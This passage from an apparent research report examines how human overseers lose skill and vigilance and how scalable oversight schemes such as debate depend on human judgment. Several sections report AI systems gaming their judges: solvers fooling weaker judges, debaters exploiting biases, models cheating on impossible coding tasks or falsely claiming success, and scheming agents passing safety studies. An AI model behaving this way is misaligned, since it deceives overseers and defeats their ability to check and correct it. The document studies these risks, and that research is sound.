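| Attention lapses because errors are rare | Anyone who checks reliable work | Minutes to weeks | They recover once they have to concentrate |
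| People defer to the machine | Anyone who sees its answer | Immediately | They have nothing to defer to |

Premise 4 is about skill that fades or never develops. Deference and lapses of attention also weaken oversight, but they can affect someone whose skill is intact, so evidence of them doesn't confirm the premise.

People can defer very strongly to AI suggestions. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers of medical images went from 79.7% correct ratings to 19.8% when an AI suggestion misled them. Experts defer too, and Gan and Gan cite research in which neither training nor instructions prevented it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents took similar shortcuts. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed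 its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan model how much skill an organization would choose to maintain if it knew that skill fades. Its reviewers look for one kind of error, such as a particular security flaw, with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The model adds up the evidence from three sources:

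total evidence = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline, 0.25 in their example, is what people could notice without special training. If reviewers raise false alarms on 5% of sound work, the standard statistical model of detection gives

share of errors detected = Φ(√(total evidence) − 1.645)

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, and 1.645 is how strict reviewers must be to keep false alarms at 5%.

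Human skill adds less to detection when the checker already supplies more evidence. With no checker, one unit of human skill raises detection from 12.6% to 29.9%. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25 units, the same skill raises it from 47% to 59%. With a strong checker that contributes 16 units, it raises detection only from 99.1% to 99.4%. Practice and training cost money, so an organization with a strong checker has less reason to pay for them.

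Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that were identical except for their checkers. Each one kept the amount of skill that minimized its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. After a long period in which the checkers worked, all three failed:

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
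| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Detected five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The strong checker is still the better choice on average. Over a long simulated history that includes failures, an organization with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one with the weak checker. During failures, however, the organization with the strong checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Nobody in the model is careless or shortsighted. An organization that bore only 30% of the harm from its mistakes would keep even less skill. With the medium checker, it would detect 23% of errors at the first failure instead of 50%.

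Retraining people after a failure doesn't protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Suppose reviewers need one unit of skill, lose 10% of their skill each period, and benefit from new training only after four periods. They must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units, to have enough left for the last decision before the training helps. Accepting more false alarms would help sooner. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the strong-checker organization's detection at the first failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, although people would have to investigate much more sound work. The organization could also delay decisions until the checker is working again.

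The result depends on several assumptions, and Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration. Skill fades by 15% per period in the simulation, but nobody has measured the rate for code review. The result also requires human skill and the checker to be substitutes. A tool that produces puzzling warnings could make an expert more valuable, because someone has to interpret them. In the model, the two are always substitutes at a 5% false-alarm rate, but they may not be if the limit on false alarms is much stricter and the checker is weak. The model also adds together the evidence from people and the checker, which assumes that their mistakes are independent. If both tend to miss the same errors, the total overstates how much they catch together.

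The simulation's most important assumption for AI may be that everyone knows when the checker has failed. Detection recovers because the organization starts rebuilding skill at once. An AI reviewer is more likely to keep working but do worse on an unfamiliar kind of code without anyone noticing, so nobody would start rebuilding. The model also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. An attacker who waited for a failure would face reviewers who miss 78.5% of errors, so the 8.8% average would offer little reassurance.

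### The colonoscopy evidence

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centers used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

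The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 before the system arrived and 22.4% of 648 afterward, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

Something other than AI may have caused part of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795. Doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Busier schedules or different patients could explain this difference by lowering detection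 rates both with and without AI. It could also be due to a loss of skill that AI only partly made up for, or to chance.

The fall was also uneven. The combined rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Rates fell most at the centers where they had started highest, as regression to the mean would predict. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

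If AI did cause the fall, fading skill is a doubtful explanation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. They offer this as a reason to rule out other trends over time, but it also counts against rapid deskilling. They suggest that doctors who had become used to AI were less motivated and less focused without it. Such a lapse of attention could disappear quickly.

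A newer trial from Norway found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimeters across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
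|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterward than before, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of experience by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

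The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once AI is gone, which again fits a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on AI, which hadn't improved their detection, and so lost little when they stopped using it.

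Other studies don't settle the matter. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, but the study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary learning to offset a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that training with AI improved beginners' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI, the Polish one.

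### Pilots and programmers

Gan and Gan cite a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. A broader review of skill retention by Arthur and colleagues (1998) also found that unused cognitive skills and skills that depend on accuracy decay faster than physical ones. This is a concern for people who oversee AI, because their work is almost entirely cognitive.

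In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total flight experience did. The study was observational, so pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. But together with the work on skill retention, it makes it quite plausible that skill fades over periods longer than the three months studied in Poland.

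The most direct evidence about skill that never develops comes from an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on people learning a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Shen and Tamkin report that AI assistance affected how much people learned, and that the effect depended on how they used it. A company might therefore protect beginners' learning by changing how they work with AI instead of taking it away. The experiment studied people learning something new, so it can't show how fast an experienced reviewer's skill would fade.

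These studies support premise 4 as a general claim about practice. But none of them tested the skill the argument depends on most, the ability to judge work that is hard to check.

### Where the next reviewers come from

Experienced reviewers may keep their skill and still have no successors. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Companies save money by giving beginners' routine work to AI, but beginners used to become experts by doing that work. In their model, people gain experience at the rate

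δ × (education)^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ)

and lose a fixed share of it in every period. Here δ sets the overall speed of learning, γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, and σ, between 0 and 1, is how realistic the simulations are. Because the formula multiplies education by practice, someone with no practice gains nothing, however much they study. If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) and people lose three-quarters of their practice, they learn half as fast. An hour of simulation with σ = 0.5 replaces half an hour of real work.

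Hiring fewer beginners would take years to reduce the number of senior people. In Gan's model, next year's senior staff are those who remain from this year plus the earlier beginners who have now become senior. Suppose beginners need ten years to become senior, companies halve their hiring today, and 3.3% of senior people leave each year, the rate in one of Gan's illustrations. The number of senior people stays the same for ten years, falls by about 14% over the next ten, and eventually falls by half. Anyone who tracked only the current number of senior staff would notice the problem too late to fix it quickly.

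Gan describes this prediction as untested, and it can't be tested until the affected beginners become senior. A test would also have to measure the quality of reviewers separately from their number. Reduced hiring alone would cause a shortage of senior people, even if routine work taught nobody anything. Only a decline in the judgment of individual senior people would show that the lost practice mattered.

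The first step, fewer jobs for beginners, may already be happening. Gan cites payroll data in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other workers, after late 2022. In résumé data from about 65 million US workers, junior employment at companies that advertised for people to integrate generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other companies within six quarters, mostly because hiring slowed. Senior employment showed no break in trend. But jobs exposed to AI also tend to be jobs people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler (2026) accounted for both AI exposure and remote work, the link between AI and hiring shrank sharply and often disappeared.

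The delay also makes training future reviewers matter less if AI keeps improving at its current pace. A shortage of reviewers in the 2040s is a serious problem only if people still need to judge AI's work then. By that time, AI may do the work itself or teach beginners far better than routine tasks did. Reviewers who stop paying attention or defer too readily to AI, however, can cause harm this year.

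### The price of vigilance

People also need a reason to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI's errors become rarer, according to a summary from the school.

Suppose careful checking catches any error but takes effort that the reviewer would need $1 to make up for, and the employer pays a bonus whenever the final result is correct. Careful checking changes the result only if the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $10 to make the effort worthwhile. At 1% it has to be $100, and at 0.1%, $1,000. The employer also pays that bonus for nearly every item, because the AI is nearly always right.

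Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to motivate reviewers grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. This holds even for schemes that use random spot checks, bonuses for high average accuracy, or comparisons between reviewers. Under simple schemes, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p, though it might grow more slowly under more elaborate ones.

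One proposed solution is to plant errors. If the employer corrupts 5% of the AI's answers and pays $20 for each planted error that a reviewer corrects, careful checking earns an average of $1 per item however reliable the AI is. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from ordinary work. Bainbridge advised against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That objection is weaker here. The employer announces the scheme and knows which errors were planted, so reviewers needn't conclude that the AI itself is unreliable.

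These are theoretical results about people who care only about pay and effort. A doctor may check carefully out of concern for patients or fear of losing a license. The proof by Yin and colleagues also assumes there are no fines. A large enough penalty for missing an error could keep people careful without a large bonus, though the penalty, like the bonus, would have to grow as errors became rarer. So the theory probably overstates the problem for professionals with strong duties and better describes anonymous, low-paid labeling work. It may understate the problem for hard-to-check work, because an employer who never learns which results were correct can't pay for accuracy.

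According to Wharton, some employers might rationally choose a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged. A system with predictable weaknesses would be better, because people would know where to look. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let AI take a task and when to step in "an incredibly powerful skill". In the same discussion, Prasanna Tambe, another Wharton professor, suggests taking AI away from time to time so that people stay in practice.

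### Practice rules and simulators

Gan and Gan describe US rules that already require such practice in aviation and nuclear power. To fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days. To keep an active license, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practice specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

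However, a rule can count the wrong thing. A pilot can make three landings without spending much time flying by hand. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots flew manually. An AI company that told its engineers to review some code without AI help would also need to record whether they did.

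How much practice people need depends on what they learn from. In a model that *The Institutional Window* takes from Singh and colleagues, people learn only from cases in which the AI fails. The smallest share of cases they must work on actively to keep their skill is

γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much a person learns from a failure, and γ is how fast they forget. Taking φ = 1 and γ = 0.05 for illustration, the share is 20% when the AI fails one time in five and 91% when it fails one time in 200. A reliable AI system would then save hardly any work, because people would have to keep doing nearly all of it to stay in practice.

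But this depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct work. A radiologist who reads a normal scan before seeing the AI's answer, then compares the two, probably learns something. If checking a correct answer teaches a fifth as much as catching a failure, the 91% falls to about 20%. *The Institutional Window* is right that the required share still rises as AI gets more reliable, but it may rise too little to matter.

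Tests can also help restore the record of who judges well, the other loss described in premise 4. But small tests are imprecise. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, a reviewer's detection rate falls from 50% to about 45% after one period without practice. A test with 100 flawed and 100 sound items couldn't reliably detect that change, so an organization would need larger tests, longer intervals, or results combined across many reviewers.

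Simulators can replace routine work as training where they teach the same skill. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues (2011), in which medical simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to create personalized simulations that teach far more efficiently than ordinary work. Simulations can also often present rare emergencies that someone might wait years to see at work.

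According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but trainees need a realistic one to learn quick and accurate reactions, and one that changes over time to learn to spot faults that develop over time. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainees have to prepare for such faults by practicing general strategies on problems that are new to them, even if the trainer knows the answer. Simulation should therefore be a better substitute for practice at finding bugs than for practice at judging designs, since a trainer can plant a bug in a program but may not know which of two designs will cause trouble in five years.

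## What scalable oversight proposals require of human judges

If people are losing practice at judging, plans for supervising more capable AI are safer the less they depend on human judgment. According to premise 5, they all depend on it somewhere. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, three of the best-known plans, date from 2018. Each substitutes easier judgments for one that is too hard for a person. A fourth approach, generalization, trains an AI system on work people can check and relies on the training carrying over to work they can't.

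### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training AI systems with a game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

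After training, the systems can answer questions without debating. Humans judge the debate at step 4. They don't need to know the answer, but they have to recognize which side is right after each has attacked the other's claims. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose an AI system called Alice says there are 26. Alice must say how many are in each half of the range, so her count for at least one half must be too high. A second system, Bob, challenges that half, and Alice must split it again. After about seven rounds, they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether Alice's figures add up and whether that number is prime.

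But Alice chooses where to put the extra prime. If Alice picks 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13, a judge who doesn't notice will side with Alice, even though the judge is right about the other 99 numbers. Average accuracy is therefore a poor test of a debate judge, because a dishonest debater can look for the judge's one mistake and steer the debate toward it.

A judge who checks answers directly can supervise only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. In theory, debate between perfect debaters lets the same judge supervise problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript. These results show how few human answers a debate needs, but they don't establish whether people would answer correctly.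 *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgment as an oracle, a function that returns yes or no to any question.

Irving and colleagues warned that people judging a debate may side with whatever they already believe, and may have to judge a step in a proof without knowing what its terms mean. Many conclusions also rest on several weak pieces of evidence together, whereas a debate follows a single line of argument. Debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the stated confidence was too high. But the judge would then have to reason well about probabilities, which people often find hard. The paper's experiment avoided these difficulties by using an image classifier as the judge. When two debaters chose which six pixels of a handwritten digit the classifier received, its accuracy rose from 59.4%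 to 88.9%.

### Amplification and recursive reward modeling

In iterated amplification, people break hard questions into easier ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a cycle:

1. A person takes a question and asks copies of an AI system a series of smaller questions.
2. The person combines the replies into an answer.
3. A second model learns to imitate how the person chose the questions and combined the replies, so that it can do this many more times.
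4. The first system learns to give the combined answers directly, and the cycle starts again with a better assistant.

At first the assistant is useless, so the person can answer only the questions they could have answered alone. Once the assistant has learned those answers, the person can answer slightly harder questions with its help. If all goes well, the final system approximates an enormous team of copies of that person.

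The person has to judge which smaller questions would help and what the replies add up to. Nothing else in the process defines a good answer. Suppose the person wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design. The assistant might correctly report how each component could fail, but if the person never asks about failures that involve two components at once, the answer will leave those out. Later cycles will then build on the incomplete answer.

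The experiments by Christiano and colleagues didn't test how well people split up questions, because a hand-written program did the splitting. The AI system learned five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of solved questions when trained on correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

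Recursive reward modeling instead gives people help with evaluating results. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe these steps:

1. A person judges the results of an AI system's attempts at a task.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments.
3. The system trains on the reward model's scores, so nobody has to rate every attempt.
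4. The trained system helps people judge results on a harder task, and the process repeats.

Someone using an AI system to plan a city's bus routes could have one assistant estimate travel times and another estimate costs. They would still have to decide whether the assistants had measured everything important, and whether faster trips for most riders justified longer walks for some.

Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing the right behavior. One exception they give is a yes-or-no question, since someone who can't work out the answer can't easily check it either. For these questions, they suggest also asking for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to write. That helps only if wrong answers come with worse explanations, but training a system for human approval teaches it to make every explanation look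 good.

### Generalization

Proposals that rely on generalization don't require people to judge the hardest work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, imagines physics problems at three levels of difficulty, and people can evaluate answers only at the first two. Developers train an AI system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that a system trained on problems people can evaluate will also do well at level 3.

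Someone still has to judge whether moving from level 2 to level 3 is like moving from level 1 to level 2. The two steps may differ, because people can no longer catch mistakes at level 3. Carlsmith notes that the test fails if the AI system deliberately manipulates the evidence, for example by behaving well only where people can check. A developer makes this judgment about a whole system rather than each answer, so they can take much more care over it, but a mistake affects everything the system does at level 3.

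In a safety research example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers want an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether another system is honest, but this work is hard to supervise. They could instead train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score. If those tests don't reliably measure honesty, though, the system only learns to predict the results of flawed tests. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that AI's skill at ordinary writing isn't evidence that training on checkable work carries over to hard-to-supervise work, because developers can train directly on people's ratings of writing.

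| Method | What a person decides | What the decision has to be like |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Which side is right | Free of mistakes that a debater could predict and exploit |
| Amplification | What to ask and what the replies add up to | Complete enough to cover whatever could change the answer |
| Recursive reward modeling | Whether a result is good, given the assistants' reports | Sound even where the assistants make mistakes |
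| Generalization | Whether success on checkable work predicts success elsewhere | Right the first time if nobody would notice a failure |

Human judgment therefore plays a part in all four, but it doesn't always have to be perfect. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI agent doing research inside a company won't sabotage it. The argument makes four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will stay honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The last claim leaves room for occasional mistakes by the judges, but the second requires them to be good enough that honesty is usually the winning strategy.

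### Debates with human judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which short debates did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a text. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

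For their own experiments, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. Each participant picked the statement they believed, read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

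This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give. More than half of the improvement came from raising people's accuracy to 50%. Combining several judges' decisions by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In another experiment, people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could also be chance.

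The style of an argument can sway judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 AI debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or faulty logic. Across 369 participants, these techniques shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique.

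Trained debaters might sway people more or less than this. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had moved at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the jargon or the bad logic. Debate relies on such replies. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and a system that had practiced on millions of debates might discover far more effective techniques.

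More capable AI systems are also harder to judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes research in which judges agreed more often with a single adviser as the adviser got stronger, and became less accurate as a result. Having an opponent argue against the adviser helps, but may not help enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

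### Training with a weaker AI judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used math problems to study what happens when systems do train to win. One Gemini model learned to solve problems and criticize solutions. The judge, a smaller and weaker Gemini model, read the solution and the criticism, then decided whether the final answer was correct. In a comparison run, the judge saw only the solution.

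Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic was added, the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones held roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used an answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key. Accuracy with the critic then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because developers without an answer key couldn't see accuracy start to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

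In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critics to 150 words, though the limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. They think models probably learn to exploit the judge by default when debate training has no such restrictions.

These debates do not refute premise 5, even though no person judged them. People noticed how the critic was winning, chose the limit, and used an answer key to confirm that accuracy had not dropped. They would have needed sound judgment to notice if the judge had favored something less obvious than length on a question with no known answer.

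AI judges are not a reliable substitute for human ones. When Carro and colleagues had AI models judge their debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That fall could be due to chance.

### Testing on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure whether an oversight method works only on questions whose answers they know, but they want to use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Kenton and colleagues therefore used math, and they point out that anyone with correct answers would simply train on them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly used claims about COVID-19 that were already established as true or false. Its judges couldn't see the scientific sources and had to rely on what the AI systems told them.

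A more realistic test compares non-experts with experts. It is called "sandwiching" because the AI system's ability lies between the two groups'. Ajeya Cotra described the idea in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it in 2022. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. Non-experts try the questions alone and then with an AI system and the oversight method being tested, and researchers score both attempts against the experts' answers. Carlsmith suggests having physicists from other fields use AI to reproduce recent results in string theory, provided the AI hasn't seen them. Bowkis and colleagues propose using completed research projects whose results came out after the AI system's training cutoff.

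If the non-experts do well, the method has helped them judge beyond their own knowledge. But the test can't detect errors that the experts share. In 1880, a method that led non-experts to agree with physicists about the aether would have gotten a perfect score, even though the physicists were wrong. The test also can't show how well the method would work on a system that is better than every expert, because nobody could write the answer key.

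Scalable oversight may also fail when the work is too far beyond the judges' understanding. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if they split the work into many small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it. String theorists might likewise be unable to evaluate superhuman string theory.

Relying on such tests is also a form of generalization, since it assumes a method that worked on physics will also work on safety research. Yet Bowkis and colleagues suggest using scalable oversight to check whether generalization has worked, so each approach may need the other to validate it. Success in many different fields would still be meaningful evidence, but it would be weaker evidence about work where people have no answer key, because an AI system that has learned to please its judges can do so there without anyone noticing.

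### How approved research can still be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues apply these doubts to a plan for automating alignment research. Under this plan, AI agents help produce the evidence that the next, more capable agent is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't scheming and argues that the assessment could still be disastrously wrong. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

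1. Nobody can safely measure whether a powerful AI system would do serious harm, so researchers have to infer it from indirect evidence such as honesty tests.
2. People make systematic errors in such inferences, and AI agents that learn from their judgments will repeat them.
3. Training for approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
4. Splitting the assessment into smaller tasks doesn't remove the need for judgment, because some of those tasks are hard to judge too.
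5. Studies share assumptions and methods, so their errors are correlated, and treating them as independent makes the assessment overconfident.
6. In most sciences, later results expose mistakes. Here, people might discover the mistake only after a dangerous system was in use.

Some invented numbers show how the third step works. Suppose an AI system's research contains 100 mistakes, of which 80 are conspicuous and 20 are subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Training might teach the system to stop making the mistakes that reviewers catch, or it might teach the system to turn half of the conspicuous mistakes they catch into subtle ones:

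| | Before training | The system stops making caught mistakes | The system also makes some mistakes subtler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous mistakes | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Subtle mistakes | 20 | 18 | 54 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 74% | 35% | 20% |
| Mistakes that get through | 26 | 17 | 49 |

Training can teach an AI system to avoid mistakes that reviewers would catch, or to hide them. Reviewers catch a much smaller share of the remaining mistakes in both cases, but avoiding mistakes improves the research. Reviewers can therefore miss a larger share of the errors without the research being less reliable. The danger depends on how often training teaches a system to hide mistakes instead of avoiding them.

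There is evidence that this happens. The solver that trained without a critic became less accurate as the judge's approval rose. Greenblatt's reports of AI systems overselling unfinished work fit the same pattern. Bowkis and colleagues also cite companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so these figures are better evidence of AI systems' willingness to mislead than of reviewers' ability to notice.

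AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing another AI system might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to that system that it is being tested. The mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a reviewer used to human researchers might never check for it.

The paper's example for the fourth step is deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about a different model. However finely this question is split, it can't be answered by looking something up, and experts may disagree about the answer. Nobody yet knows how often the pieces of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole.

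### Ten studies with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with ten papers that all find evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They don't give numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose researchers think before the studies that there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. An honest agent passes every study. There is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent also passes every study. If the theory is right, each study independently has a 50% chance of missing the scheming.

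A single study therefore misses scheming 55% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Someone who treats the studies as independent calculates that a scheming agent would pass all ten with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. The true probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10.1%. After ten reassuring studies, the two calculations give very different results:

- Assuming independence, the chance that the agent is scheming is (0.2 × 0.0025)/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.0025), or about 0.06%.
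- Allowing for the shared theory, it is (0.2 × 0.101)/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.101), or about 2.5%.

The true risk is about 39 times as high as the naive estimate, even though each study's uncertainty estimate was correct. Ninety more studies of the same kind would leave the risk at about 2.4%. A single study that tested the theory itself, and reduced the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 1%, would lower the risk to about 0.3%.

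A careful assessor who knew about the shared theory could do this calculation. But some shared assumptions are unknown, and AI agents with the same training are likely to have more of them in common than a diverse group of people would. Existing oversight methods don't help much with this problem. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into deductions, and the conclusion follows if every step holds, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors may be correlated. An agent could make the task easier by selecting a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its selection.

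### Work that is unsafe to check by trial

The sixth step separates alignment from most other research that is hard to judge. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to a patient tests it very directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show how it works in a person.

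This trade-off is less severe in research on making AI more capable. A good research idea eventually leads to higher benchmark scores or more profit, and a failed attempt usually wastes only time and money. Alignment researchers can't release a misaligned superintelligence and correct its training after the catastrophe. Griffin concludes that capabilities may advance faster than the research needed to make them safe, even if alignment is solvable in principle.

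The argument depends on whether alignment researchers can find tests that are reasonably safe and reasonably direct. They have such tests for today's systems, which often misbehave openly and when little is at stake. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, experience with one generation should be a fairly good guide to the next. That experience is least reliable when a system first becomes able both to cause serious harm and to hide that it would do so, because nobody could have observed a system with both abilities before.

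### Using checkable research to make the rest safer

The most promising reply to these worries is to automate the checkable part of alignment research first, then use it to help people judge the rest better. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, they only check whether a number went up. In the second, "normal science", they interpret experiments and test predictions, which requires judgment but has a strong record of correcting mistakes. In the third, conceptual research such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can't check their conclusions against results and mostly have to think and argue.

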